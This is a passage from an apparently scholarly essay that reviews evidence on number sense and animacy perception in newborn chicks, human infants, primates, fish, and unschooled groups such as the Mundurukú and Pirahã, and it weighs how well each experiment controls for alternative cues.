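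In *Arithmetic in newborn chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani and colleagues adapted this idea to imprinting. Each chick grew up with five identical balls. On the third or fourth day, it watched three of the balls go behind one screen and two go behind another, either all together or one by one. Once released, the chick tended to look behind the screen that hid three.

In the hardest version, the experimenters first hid all five balls and then moved some of them, one at a time and in full view, from one screen to the other. There were four conditions:

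| Balls at the start (screen A, screen B) | Moved from A to B | Balls at the end (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5, 0 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 1 | 1 | 3, 2 |
| 5, 0 | 2 | 3, 2 |

The chicks chose the screen that hid more balls at the end, and two simple rules can't explain this. Choosing the screen that had more balls at the start would always lead them to A, which is wrong in the first two conditions, and following the last ball to move would always lead them to B, which is wrong in the other two. The chicks must have combined what they saw at the start with what they saw later.

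It's less clear what the chicks combined. Four or five balls behind one screen is more than the three a chick seems able to track, so object files alone do not easily explain the result. The balls were also identical, so a chick that added and subtracted amounts of red would have made the same choices. Rugani and colleagues ruled this out for the simple choice between two and three by changing the objects' sizes so that the two sets matched in total area or total outline. They do not seem to have used this control for the transfers.

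#### The limit at three

Other experiments tested how firm the limit of three is. In the 2017 study, Rugani and colleagues hid objects one at a time, three behind one screen and four behind another. Ten chicks chose the larger set on 54% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance. Another eleven chicks saw the same numbers in small groups, as 2 + 1 against 2 + 2, and chose correctly on 65% of trials. Grouping also helps human infants. Fourteen-month-olds remember four hidden objects if they see them as two pairs, but not if they see them as a single set.

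This looks like another quirk that chicks and infants share, although the chicks could have used a simpler strategy. In 2 + 1 against 2 + 2, one screen hides an object that arrived alone, and a chick that avoided that screen would be right every time. Rugani and colleagues argue against this explanation because chicks failed at 3 + 1 against 3 + 2, where the same strategy would have worked. But chicks given two-hour breaks between blocks of trials also passed that test, with 61% correct, so the simpler strategy remains possible.

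Making the objects easier to tell apart also helps. Rugani, Loconsole and colleagues (2022) found that chicks could tell 3 from 4 if they had grown up with seven different bird-like faces, but not if they had grown up with seven copies of one face (*Processing Individually Distinctive Schematic-Faces Supports Proto-Arithmetical Counting in the Young Domestic Chicken*). This fits a system that records each individual, since distinct individuals are easier to keep apart in memory.

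#### One comparison, two opposite preferences

In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin (2026) gave two groups of day-old chicks, 35 in each, a choice between five items and nine. The first group had spent 24 hours with seven identical red balls. In a six-minute test, these chicks spent about 60 seconds longer near nine balls than near five. The second group had hatched in darkness and then spent an hour watching 360 displays of coloured shapes, always in even numbers. These chicks spent about 55 seconds longer near the five.

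Loconsole and colleagues explain the second preference by how sets divide. Nine things can form three equal groups, but five can't be split into equal groups of more than one, because five is prime. After an hour of seeing evenly divisible sets, chicks might find a set of five lopsided and therefore interesting. The 2026 experiment can't distinguish this from a preference for the smaller set, since five was both prime and smaller. An earlier experiment with the same method is better evidence for their explanation, because chicks there preferred the prime number even when it was larger.

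Opposite preferences do not require separate ways of perceiving quantity, although the title refers to distinct mechanisms. A chick could use one estimate of quantity both to find the most companions and to notice an unusual display. The experiment does show that preference is a poor measure of what an animal can tell apart. If the experimenters had averaged the results from equal numbers of chicks in each group, they would have found no preference. This matters because both sides of the main dispute about number in animals rely on tests where animals showed no preference.

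### Number or amount of stuff

Three balls usually have more total surface and outline than two, and they take up more space or sit closer together. An animal that responds to any of these differences can seem to respond to number. Around 1941, the German zoologist Otto Koehler began testing birds with sets of grains and dots. He hid behind a panel so that his face could not cue the birds, as questioners' faces had cued the horse Clever Hans. According to *Numerical abilities in non-humans* (Rugani and Regolin, 2021), critics still complained that he had not controlled for cues such as size and brightness.

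These cues are hard to remove all at once. Suppose each set consists of n equal squares with sides of length a, so its total area is na² and its total perimeter is 4na. Two sets with the same total area and the same total perimeter must have the same a, and therefore the same n. So if the sets differ in number, an experimenter can match their total area or their total perimeter, but not both.

The most damaging evidence comes from chicks. In *Summation of large numerousness by newborn chicks*, Rugani, Regolin and Vallortigara (2011) hid red squares one at a time behind two screens. When all the squares were the same size, chicks chose nine over six on 66.8% of trials and ten over five on 69.4%. When the smaller set had larger squares, so that the total area or perimeter matched, the figures fell to 50.4% and 53.3%, neither reliably different from chance.

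This does not show that the chicks were following area or perimeter alone. When perimeters were matched, the six large squares had one and a half times the total area of the nine small ones. A chick guided only by area should have gone to the six, but the average was 53% for the nine. When areas were matched, the nine squares had over a fifth more perimeter than the six, but the average for the nine was 47.5%. Each average comes from only four chicks, so neither rules out a moderate preference.

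Rugani and colleagues suggest that the chicks' preference for more companions and their preference for bigger ones cancelled out. This is reasonable, since preferences can easily mask what a chick perceives. But when they raised chicks with objects of various sizes, to weaken the attraction of large ones, the chicks still had no preference between five and ten. They conclude that for large hidden sets, chicks succeed only if number and the other cues are consistent.

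#### The controls that chicks pass

Chicks do better with small sets. In *Discrimination of small numerosities in young chicks* (2008), Rugani, Regolin and Vallortigara trained chicks to peck at a card with a particular number of shapes, then tested them without a reward. Some test cards had a bar across the shapes. When the bar hid half of each of two red circles, the visible red area matched that of one whole circle, but the chicks still chose the number they had learned. This control works whether or not chicks complete hidden shapes, because even if they do not, they see two red patches rather than one. The chicks could use number to tell 1 from 2 and 2 from 3, including when the visible outlines matched, but not 3 from 4, 4 from 5 or 4 from 6.

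Vallortigara, Regolin and colleagues describe another experiment that removed the preference for more companions. Chicks grew up with either two or three objects that differed in colour, shape and size. They then chose between a set of two new objects and a set of three, with total surface and volume matched. The chicks chose the set with the same number of objects they had grown up with. Chicks drawn to more stuff or bigger things would not have behaved like this.

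Variety may also help with large numbers. Rugani, Vallortigara and Regolin (2013), in *Numerical Abstraction in Young Domestic Chicks (Gallus gallus)*, raised chicks with two displays of elements that varied in colour, size and shape, and put food near one display. The chicks later approached the number paired with food, in comparisons up to 10 against 20, even when other cues were controlled or unavailable. They succeeded at 6 against 9 and 5 against 10, which chicks had failed with matched squares in the 2011 study. Perhaps chicks learn to ignore size if it varies enough, although varying size alone did not work in 2011. The 2011 chicks also had to remember sets they could no longer see.

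#### Whether each control leaves another cue

Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, criticised an experiment on whether chicks associate small numbers with the left. They objected that at least one other cue still varied with number in every control condition. This objection applies more widely. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response* that their three conditions each controlled for different cues, and that one controlled for overall area.

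That reply counters the claim that the chicks followed area throughout. It does not fully answer Shaki and Fischer, because the chicks could have used a different uncontrolled cue each time. This becomes less plausible as more controls are added, since the chicks would have to keep switching to whichever cue happened to lead to the same choice as number.

Varying the other cues at random controls for them better than matching them one by one. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, showed flashing dots to newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything before. The size, outline, density and overall spread of the dots changed randomly, so none of these was a reliable guide to number. The chicks still responded differently to changes in number at a ratio of 1:3. This is the best evidence that chicks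 represent number without having learned to, but only for a very large difference. Human newborns passed at the same ratio, in a test with the added advantage of using sounds, which have no area or outline.

Experiments with fish and monkeys had controls too. In their last experiment, Bisazza and colleagues let guppies see only one member of a shoal at a time and matched the shoals for overall space, density or the area from which the fish were visible. Newborns spent about 30 minutes near three fish and 18 minutes near two, and juveniles also preferred eight to four. In the apple experiment, monkeys chose three small pieces over one large piece with the same total volume.

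| Experiment | Comparison | Control for other cues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks, hidden balls, 2009 | 2 and 3 | Area or outline matched | Chose 3 |
| Chicks, balls moved between screens, 2009 | 2 and 3 at the end | Apparently none | Chose 3 |
| Chicks, trained on cards, 2008 | 1 and 2; 2 and 3 | Area and outline matched, partly by covering | Chose the trained number |
| Chicks, hidden squares, 2011 | 6 and 9; 5 and 10 | Area or perimeter matched | No preference |
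| Chicks, varied elements, 2013 | Up to 10 and 20 | Cues controlled or unavailable | Chose the number paired with food |
| Chicks, flashing dots, 2024 | Ratio of 1:3 | Cues varied at random | Told them apart |
| Chicks, balls or shapes, 2026 | 5 and 9 | None | Preference depended on experience |
| Guppies, one visible at a time, 2010 | 2 and 3; 4 and 8 | Space, density or visibility matched | Chose the larger shoal |
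| Monkeys, pieces of apple, 2000 | 1 and 3 | Volume matched | Chose 3 |

The objection therefore fails as a general account of animals' behaviour, but it holds for several well-known results. It also applies to human infants, who often respond to total amount when the objects in a small set are identical, and to number when they differ. Chicks seem to do much the same, and this similarity is better evidence for a common system than their success at telling three from two.

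Rugani and Regolin think the contrast between number and amount is partly artificial, because anything an animal can see or hear has a size or a duration. They suggest that a sense of number may be part of a general system for estimating quantities. If so, the variable that chicks, fish and people share could be quantity, with number as one form of it. Animals often have good reason to prefer another form, such as mass. Pigeons that had learned which symbols stood for which rewards could add two symbols together, but when the number of pieces of food did not match their total mass, they chose the greater mass and ignored the number.

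## Agency: from cues of animacy to goals

A chick will imprint on a ball or a cardboard triangle if it sees nothing better, but it is more attracted to some objects than others, and many of these move like living things. Psychologists use the term "animacy cues" for perceptible signs of a living thing, such as self-started motion, changes of speed and face-like patterns. These cues affect human adults even in very simple displays. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as characters fighting each other.

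Researchers use "agency detection" for at least three abilities, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Ability | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Responding to an animacy cue | A preference for a display with the cue over a matched display without it |
| Representing a thing as the source of its own motion | Different expectations about two identical things, depending on how each began to move |
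| Representing a thing as having a goal | An expectation about what the thing will do when its circumstances change |

An animal can see a cue, but an inner source of motion and a goal are latent variables that it would have to infer. It could respond to the cue without representing either variable, much as a moth flies to a lamp without knowing what a lamp is. One test is whether the animal draws further conclusions from the cue. If a chick represents a disc as able to move itself, seeing the disc start from rest should change what the chick expects when the disc meets an obstacle.

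### Walking figures made of dots

The psychologist Gunnar Johansson fixed small lights to people's joints and filmed them so that only the lights were visible. Viewers still saw people walking or dancing. For *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato made similar displays of 13 dots from videos of a hen and a cat walking. They tested 765 chicks that had hatched in darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a treadmill in the dark, because earlier work had found that such preferences develop only with some physical activity. It then spent six minutes in a runway with a different display at each end.

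The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the same dots rotating as a rigid shape or moving at random. They also preferred the cat to both, and had no preference between the cat and the hen, even though cats may eat chicks. They did not prefer the hen to a "scrambled" hen either, in which the experimenters had shifted each dot by a centimetre in a random direction without changing how it moved. People see the scrambled version as some kind of creature, but not as a hen.

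Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that chicks like semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart, as the two ends of a bone do, while the distances between others change. But scrambling the dots disrupts many of these fixed distances. If two dots mark the ends of a swinging leg bone and one is shifted by a centimetre, the distance between them changes as the leg swings. The scrambled hen does keep the path and speed of each dot, so the chicks may have been responding to how single dots moved, which is a simpler cue than an arrangement of joints.

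Human newborns show a similar pattern. According to *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, two-day-old babies prefer a walking chicken made of dots to rigid motion and to the same chicken upside down, but have no preference between a coherent figure and a scrambled one. This shared indifference to scrambling looks like a signature limit. It also fits the simpler cue, because turning the figure upside down changes every dot's path, while scrambling only changes each path's position.

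The human results are mixed. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* found the opposite preference when newborns saw only one dot. This confirms that newborns can tell biological from non-biological motion, but a baby may look longer at something because it is attractive or because it is odd. In another study, two-month-olds showed no preference between a walking figure and a set of moving dots.

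*Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reports that spiders and several species of fish can also tell biological from non-biological motion. In one of the fish studies (Larsch and Baier, 2018), young zebrafish followed a projected dot if it moved in short bursts, as swimming zebrafish do. This cue is closer to how zebrafish move than the chicks' cue is to how a hen moves. Chicks and fish may share a tendency to approach things that move like a companion but differ in which movements attract them.

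### Things that start by themselves

Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, tested whether chicks notice how a movement begins. Newly hatched chicks spent about 90 minutes watching a repeating animation of two ovals. Oval A moved until it touched oval B, then stopped, and B immediately moved off at the same speed and for the same distance. The ovals were different colours, and the experimenters varied which colour played which part. Human adults see A as launching B, an effect Albert Michotte described in the 1940s.

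Each chick then had six minutes in a runway with A at one end and B at the other. The two ovals now moved in matching ways, so any preference had to come from what the chick had seen earlier. Other chicks watched sequences in which adults see both ovals as moving by themselves. Mascalzoni, in *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, her doctoral thesis, gives the results:

| What the chicks watched | Chicks | Time near the oval that moved first |
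|---|---|---|
| A touches B, and B moves at once | 102 | 60.7% |
| B moves away, then A moves, with no contact | 137 | 45.0% |
| A touches B, and B moves three seconds later | 123 | 51.0% |

Only the first figure is reliably different from 50%, so the chicks were not just choosing the oval that moved first or the one that bumped into the other. But the difference between an immediate launch and a delayed one is only just significant, at 9.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.7.

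In an immediate launch, A both starts by itself and causes B to move, and a chick might prefer A for either reason. So a fourth group of 75 chicks watched a launch with screens that hid how A started and how B stopped. The chicks could still see A cause B's motion, but they couldn't see whether A had started by itself. Mascalzoni and colleagues conclude from the four experiments that newly hatched chicks are sensitive to self-propulsion.

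The chicks did more than respond to a cue in view, because they had to relate two movements and remember which oval had done what. But they could have passed by remembering which colour had been more interesting. The experiment did not test whether they expected A to be able to do anything else, such as turn round.

Mascalzoni describes a 2009 study in which Yuyan Luo and colleagues showed infants aged five to six and a half months a box that either moved by itself or was inert. The infants were surprised when the inert box reversed direction, stayed still when hit, or hung in mid-air when released, but not when the self-moving box did the same things. Because the boxes looked identical, the infants must have judged what each could do from what they had already seen it do. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) discusses the related finding that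 infants look longer when an animal-like thing that moves by itself turns out to be hollow.

This is good evidence that infants represent an inner source of motion, but five-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn about animals and people. According to Lemaire and Vallortigara, newborns can distinguish self-propelled objects from pushed ones, but that shows only that they respond to the cue.

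Marc Hauser's 1998 experiment tested which objects cotton-top tamarins expect to change location. The tamarins saw an object in one of two connected chambers. An experimenter briefly hid both chambers, then revealed the object in the same chamber or the other one. The tamarins looked longer, a sign of surprise, when a non-living object had changed chambers, whether it was inert or self-propelled, but not when a living thing had. As Mascalzoni points out, the difference between living and non-living things explains these results better than self-propulsion does, and the monkeys were adults that could have learned that difference from experience.

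### Changes of speed and upward motion

An object that speeds up with nothing touching it seems to have its own source of energy. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, put chicks of three breeds in a running wheel between two screens. On one screen, a red disc moved at a constant 4.64 cm per second. On the other, the disc moved at 3.37 cm per second, abruptly sped up to 19.64 for the middle third of its path, then slowed again. Both discs had the same average speed. Chicks tested within a day of hatching ran, on average, 59% of their total distance towards the disc that changed speed. This figure covers the 88 of 117 chicks that moved, and the standardised effect was about 0.3, similar to that in the launching experiment.

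Vallortigara's *Born Knowing* describes a control that bears on whether chicks simply find constant motion boring. A screen hid the moment when the disc changed speed. Chicks could still see it move at different speeds before and after the screen, but their preference disappeared. The preference therefore depends on seeing the change itself, although the change might attract chicks because it is sudden and not because they take the disc to be alive.

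Di Giorgio, Lunghi and colleagues (2021), in *Newborns’ sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*, found that human newborns preferred an object that sped up and then slowed down, the pattern the chicks saw. They showed no preference for an object that changed speed only once, or for one that slowed down and then sped up. Vallortigara suggests a possible reason why the order matters. A reaching hand speeds up at first and slows down near its target, and a fetus's hands seem to move this way too, so babies might have learned the pattern from their own movements in the womb. A chick could not have learned it by reaching, so the same preference may have different origins in the two species.

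Living things can also move upwards unaided, while most lifeless things stay still or fall. In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) showed chicks hatched in darkness a red circle moving upwards on one screen and an identical circle moving downwards on another for 20 minutes. The median preference for the upward circle was 60.5% among 55 chicks when both circles accelerated at the rate of a falling object, and 63.2% among 51 chicks when both moved at constant speed. Another 31 chicks strongly preferred a downward-moving circle to a blank screen, so the preference for upward motion was not due to avoiding things that come down from above.

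Human adults judge upward-moving objects to be more animate than downward-moving ones, but Bliss and colleagues leave open whether human newborns share the chicks' preference. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) did not find a preference for objects with a stable front and back, although this is a plausible cue of animacy because most animals travel head first. Such null results are useful because a list of animacy cues that included every property of animals would explain very little.

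### A preference that fades within days

The preference for changing speed is short-lived. Versace and colleagues kept other chicks in darkness until three days after hatching. The 51 that moved during the test ran 49% of their distance towards the disc that changed speed, so they showed no preference. They had seen nothing that could have taught them to ignore speed changes. They also ran further overall than the younger chicks, so they had not lost interest in approaching things.

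The timing seems to depend on T3, a thyroid hormone that peaks in the chick's brain around hatching and helps to open the period in which chicks can imprint. Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, first gave day-old chicks a drug that blocks the production of T3. These chicks had no preference, while chicks injected with the same liquid minus the drug clearly preferred the disc that changed speed. The experimenters then injected three-day-old chicks with T3 itself:

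| Chicks tested on day 3 | Preference |
|---|---|
| No injection | None |
| Females, injected without T3 | The disc with constant speed |
| Females, injected with T3 | The disc that changed speed |
| Males, injected with or without T3 | None that was statistically reliable |

T3 brought the preference back, but only in females, and each group had about 15 chicks. The females injected without T3 are more puzzling, since they preferred the disc meant to look lifeless. Lorenzi and colleagues suggest that the needle frightened them, so they avoided the disc that seemed more alive. If so, these chicks could still detect changes in speed on day 3 but were no longer attracted to them.

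Other preferences also seem to depend on how much a chick wants company. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024), inexperienced female chicks preferred two dot-figure hens facing each other to two facing away, but males had no preference. Male chicks are less sociable, so they may see the difference and still have no preference.

The preference is so brief that it is doubtful whether we should call it "knowledge". Knowing that things which change speed are alive should also help a chick avoid predators, so we would expect such knowledge to last beyond the third day. An attraction that guides the chick towards a hen does not need to last, because once the chick has imprinted it can follow that particular hen. Other early preferences follow a similar course. Two-day-old chicks prefer walking dot figures, but an experiment with five-day-olds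 found no preference. In human newborns, the brain's response to a simple face-like pattern weakens over the first hours of life.

The expectation that hidden objects persist seems to last longer than this attraction, since the chicks that Wood and colleagues raised in virtual worlds still acted on it when testing began on their fifth day. Chicks may also keep some representation of living things after the attraction fades, as the frightened females suggest, but an experiment that measures only attraction cannot show this.

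Researchers who study human infants disagree in a similar way. *I like the way you move* contrasts the view that babies are born with core knowledge of animate things with the view that they are born with general attentional biases, from which they learn what animate things are. The chick experiments show that some biases are present before any visual experience, which is consistent with both views.

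### From self-started motion to goals

In a 2008 experiment that Mascalzoni describes, Gergely Csibra showed six-and-a-half-month-olds a box that reached a target by going round an obstacle, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. He then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the box still made a detour than when it went straight to the target, as though they expected it to take the efficient route. However, infants who had only seen the box go round one side looked about equally at the two routes.

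The box moved by itself in both conditions, so self-started motion was not enough to make the infants attribute a goal. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several other studies suggesting that self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for attributing goals. In one series of experiments, twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a furry blob only if it had first turned towards its target or answered an experimenter's speech with beeps. It is therefore risky to infer that chicks represent the goals of self-propelled objects from the fact that they like them.

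Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, distinguish a teleological stance, which relates an action to a goal and the physical obstacles in its way, from a mentalistic stance, which also includes beliefs and desires. Csibra's test does not require the mentalistic stance, because an infant could expect the box to go straight without supposing that it wants or believes anything.

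Studies of whether other primates attribute goals have had problems. Claudia Uller and Shaun Nichols reported in 2000 that chimpanzees do, but a retraction followed in 2001, and Uller published a new study in 2004. In 2007 Justin Wood, Marc Hauser and colleagues reported a test of efficient action with tamarins, rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees. A person touched one of two containers with an elbow. The animals tended to choose that container if the person's hands were full, which made using an elbow sensible, but not if the hands were free. A Harvard inquiry later found the records of the rhesus experiments incomplete. Wood and Hauser repeated those experiments and reported the same result in 2011. This is the best evidence that other primates interpret actions by their goals, although replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

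Lemaire and Vallortigara describe squirrel monkeys that could tell a chase from random motion after training, and dogs that could do so without any. But an animal could do this by learning to notice that one shape keeps getting closer to the other, without representing a pursuer that wants to catch something. The dogs' attention is also hard to interpret, because they paid more attention to the chase in some experiments and to the independent motion in others.

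### Beliefs

Someone who attributes beliefs to others can predict that a person will look for a toy in the wrong place if it was moved while the person was away. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues in which 18-month-olds saw an adult put a toy in one of two boxes. Another adult then moved the toy to the other box, and the first adult later tried to open the empty one. The toddlers led the first adult to the toy if that adult had been away during the move, but helped open the empty box if the adult had watched the move. In 2018, Cristina Crivello and Diane Poulin-Dubois reported that they had failed to replicate this result.

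Buttelmann's team later reported that great apes also responded differently in the two situations. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person searched for an opponent in an ape costume who had secretly moved. In 2016 they reported that the apes tended to look first where the person falsely believed the opponent to be. Cecilia Heyes objected that simpler effects of movement and memory on attention could explain the looks.

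Kano's group answered part of this objection in 2019 by giving apes experience with a barrier that was either opaque or see-through. The two kinds looked the same in the film the apes then watched. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque anticipated a search in the wrong place, and the film cannot explain this difference because all the apes saw the same one. But human versions of such looking tests have often failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution about the method.

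Rhesus monkeys seem to track what others know, but not others' false beliefs. In a 2011 study by Drew Marticorena and colleagues, monkeys looked longer when a person saw where some fruit went but then searched in the wrong place. When the person had a false belief about where the fruit was, the monkeys seemed to have no expectation about where the person would search. If the results for apes hold up, the ability to track false beliefs is shared among close relatives of humans, but not across primates in general.

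### Where the agreement lies

Distantly related species agree mainly in the cues of animacy they respond to. Chicks and human newborns both respond to dot figures, self-started motion and changes of speed, and several fish respond to life-like motion. The agreement is incomplete, since newborns' responses depend on the order of the speed changes, and zebrafish respond to bursts typical of their own swimming. The evidence on goals comes almost entirely from primates, and the evidence on beliefs is disputed even for human infants.

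Chicks may still have a concept of an agent, because the experiments with them mostly measured attraction. A better test would show a chick one disc that starts moving by itself and an identical disc that moves only when pushed, then measure the chick's surprise when each disc turned back or rose into the air. If chicks passed, they would have made the same kind of inference that infants made about Luo's boxes, and the case for a shared latent variable would be much stronger.

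For now, premise 1 has weaker support for agents than for objects. Speed changes, upward motion and self-started motion look quite different, but animals produce all three. This suggests that natural selection favoured brains that respond to signs of animals, though a chick could inherit several such responses without having one concept that unites them.

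## Human groups with little schooling or few number words

Premise 1 is about human groups as well as species. Most people in the experiments so far came from societies with schools, clocks and prices, so the adults' abilities might come partly from education. Researchers can check this by testing people who speak a language with few number words, have had little schooling or cannot read. If these people do as well as educated adults, the ability can't depend on what they lack.

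Such tests cannot show whether an ability depends on human genes, since everyone tested has them. For the same reason, agreement between human groups does little for premise 2. The groups were also less isolated than the word "remote" suggests:

| Group | Home | Schooling and outside contact | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mundurukú | Brazil | Missionaries and government institutions; some people speak Portuguese, and some have had lessons | Approximate and exact number; walking dot figures |
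| Pirahã | Brazil | Missionaries and traders | Exact number |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | On average 7.6 years of school in one sample and 3.1 in another | Placing numbers in space |
| Himba | Namibia | On average half a year of school or less; none of those in the analysis could read | Placing numbers in space |
| Shuar | Ecuador | Visits to towns, where all had seen televisions and computers | Judging intentions from motion |

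### Approximate number without number words

The Mundurukú language has number words only up to five. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers and a control group of ten French speakers. They first showed the Mundurukú between one and fifteen dots and asked how many there were. Only the words for one and two had precise meanings. People used the word for five, which can be translated as "one hand", for anything from five to nine dots. They used it on only 28% of trials with exactly five dots.

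In the next test, people saw two sets of 20 to 80 dots and pointed to the larger. All the Mundurukú groups did far better than chance, and even the youngest children were right 70.5% of the time. Accuracy fell in the same way for the Mundurukú and the French as the two sets became closer in size. The Weber fraction was 0.17 for the Mundurukú and 0.12 for the French. By the ratio formula given earlier, the Mundurukú would choose 60 dots over 50 about 77% of the time, and the French about 86%.

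Some of this gap may be due to age. The French controls were 50 years old on average, while 29 of the 55 Mundurukú belonged to groups with an average age under ten. Pica and colleagues suggest that some Mundurukú may also have been distracted because this was their first test. The gap disappeared in a test of approximate addition, in which two sets of dots moved into a can and people judged whether the total was larger than a third set. They were usually right even when each of the first two sets was smaller than the third, so they could not have succeeded just by comparing one of those sets with the third.

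The Mundurukú were also influenced by the total amount of black in a set, as chicks and infants are by total amount. They compared sets correctly 88.3% of the time when the dots were the same size, so that the larger set had more black, and 76.3% of the time when the total brightness matched. But they still did well with matched brightness, and French participants were influenced in the same way in the addition test. Schooling and number words therefore seem to make little difference to the approximate number system.

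### Where exact number breaks down

Pica and colleagues also tested exact subtraction. People saw a set of up to eight dots, watched some being taken away, and chose whether none, one or two were left. The Mundurukú were almost always right when the set started with fewer than four dots, but only 49.6% of the time when it started with eight (guessing would give 33.3%). The French did only slightly worse with larger sets. The Mundurukú results fit a model in which people subtract one rough estimate from another and pick the nearest answer.

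The Pirahã seem to have no words for exact numbers. In 2004, Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults made more errors in matching sets of objects as the sets grew beyond about three. Michael Frank and colleagues repeated his tasks in 2008. Their participants could match large sets exactly when the objects stayed in view, but made mistakes when they had to remember them. This suggests that people without number words can recognise that two sets are equal but lack a way to keep an exact quantity in mind. However, in 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that Pirahã speakers often failed to match more than three objects even when the objects stayed in view.

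All three studies found poor memory for exact large quantities, but their results differ on whether the Pirahã can match such quantities when the task doesn't require memory. Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because someone can put one nut beside each battery in a row without thinking about how many there are.

These failures matter because neither object tracking nor approximate number includes the concept of whole numbers, in which every number has an exact successor and the sequence never ends. Pica and colleagues suggest that children build this concept by learning to count. Number words alone may not be enough, since the Mundurukú have five and use three of them loosely.

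If this is right, the integers are a clear example of a concept built from core knowledge rather than contained in it. They are also evidence against a simple version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The exact size of a set is a compact, useful summary that does not depend on who is looking, but some adults with normal brains do not use it for sets larger than a few things. However, people have invented counting more than once, since the Maya had an elaborate number system long before they met Europeans. This better fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which gives a role to similar pressures as well as similar data.

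### Whether need creates exact number

Constructivists think people develop exact number concepts because their economic and social lives require them. Someone who trades, pays taxes or looks after another person's goats needs to know whether there are 30 or 31, while someone who shares food with relatives may never need to. According to da Silva Sinha, the recent debate is mainly about the role of language and symbols in representing exact numbers above three or four, since most researchers accept that humans and many other animals share the two simpler abilities.

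Evidence from the Mundurukú gives this view some support. A few Mundurukú can count slowly by matching their fingers and toes to objects, and CNRS's *Cognition and arithmetic skills among Munduruku* (2004) records an old man and a shaman counting on fingers and toes and with seeds. But people rarely use these methods, as we would expect if exact numbers were seldom worth the effort. *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group* (Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann, 2012) reports that unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea have precise concepts of number, so schooling isn't essential for such concepts.

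Nativists reply that need cannot create a concept out of nothing. Stanislas Dehaene, one of Pica's co-authors, says in Discover's *Counting Without Numbers* that the rudiments of arithmetic are probably innate in humans and many animals. This reply works well for approximate number, which newborns have before they need to trade anything, but it doesn't explain exact number. Some nativists explain exact number through language. Noam Chomsky proposed that the number faculty is an abstraction from the language faculty, which can build endlessly many sentences from a limited set of words. On this view, the Mundurukú have the capacity for exact arithmetic but do not use it.

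The Mundurukú have a full human language but still use most of their number words approximately. So the language faculty can't be sufficient for exact number, although it could be necessary. Pica and colleagues mention a few patients with severe language problems who could still do exact arithmetic. But if these patients learned arithmetic before losing language, their cases show only that language isn't needed to keep using arithmetic.

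Need does not seem to be enough either. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed. They lived among people who counted, held jobs and handled money, but they did not reliably match sets of more than three. This is hard to reconcile with a purely economic account and fits better with the view that people must learn a counting system from others, whatever they have at birth. Nativists can accept this, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether learning to count creates a new concept or brings out one already there.

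### The dispute about the number line

Many educated Europeans and Americans associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Nothing about a small quantity puts it on the left, so if chicks and unschooled people had the same bias, it would suggest that their brains share a mechanism, not that the bias reflects the structure of the world.

Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2015), in *Number-space mapping in the newborn chick resembles humans' mental number line*, reported such a bias in three-day-old chicks. Each chick learned to walk round a panel with five elements on it to find food. It then faced two identical panels, one on the left and one on the right. When both showed two elements, the chicks tended to go left, and when both showed eight, they tended to go right. Chicks that had learned with 20 elements went left when the panels showed eight. The chicks therefore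 seemed to respond to whether there were more or fewer elements than they were used to.

Christopher Harshaw suggested that the chicks might have been biased towards one side, and Madhur Mangalam and Shraddha Karve questioned whether the results demonstrated a number line. Rugani, Priftis and Regolin (2015) replied that further analysis of the data showed the concerns about bias and method were unfounded. Shaki and Fischer also doubted that the chicks were mapping numbers from left to right. eLife's *Counting chickens* describes the worry that animals' individual habits could produce the pattern. Rugani's group tested this in a later experiment and concluded that number explained the chicks' choices better than individual bias did.

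Rafael Núñez and Wim Fias made a different objection, that the experiment had not shown a linear mapping of numbers onto space. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues replied that they had not set out to find the mapping's exact shape. Their reply is fair, but a preference for one of two sides is much less than a number line, which gives each number a position and each pair of numbers a distance.

Results from other animals are mixed. Researchers at Drake University report that individual pigeons and jays strongly and consistently link number with side, but the direction varies from bird to bird. In a recent repeat of an earlier test, monkeys learned to touch the fourth circle from the bottom of a column. When the column became a row, they showed no overall preference for the fourth circle from the left over the fourth from the right.

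#### Tsimane and Himba adults

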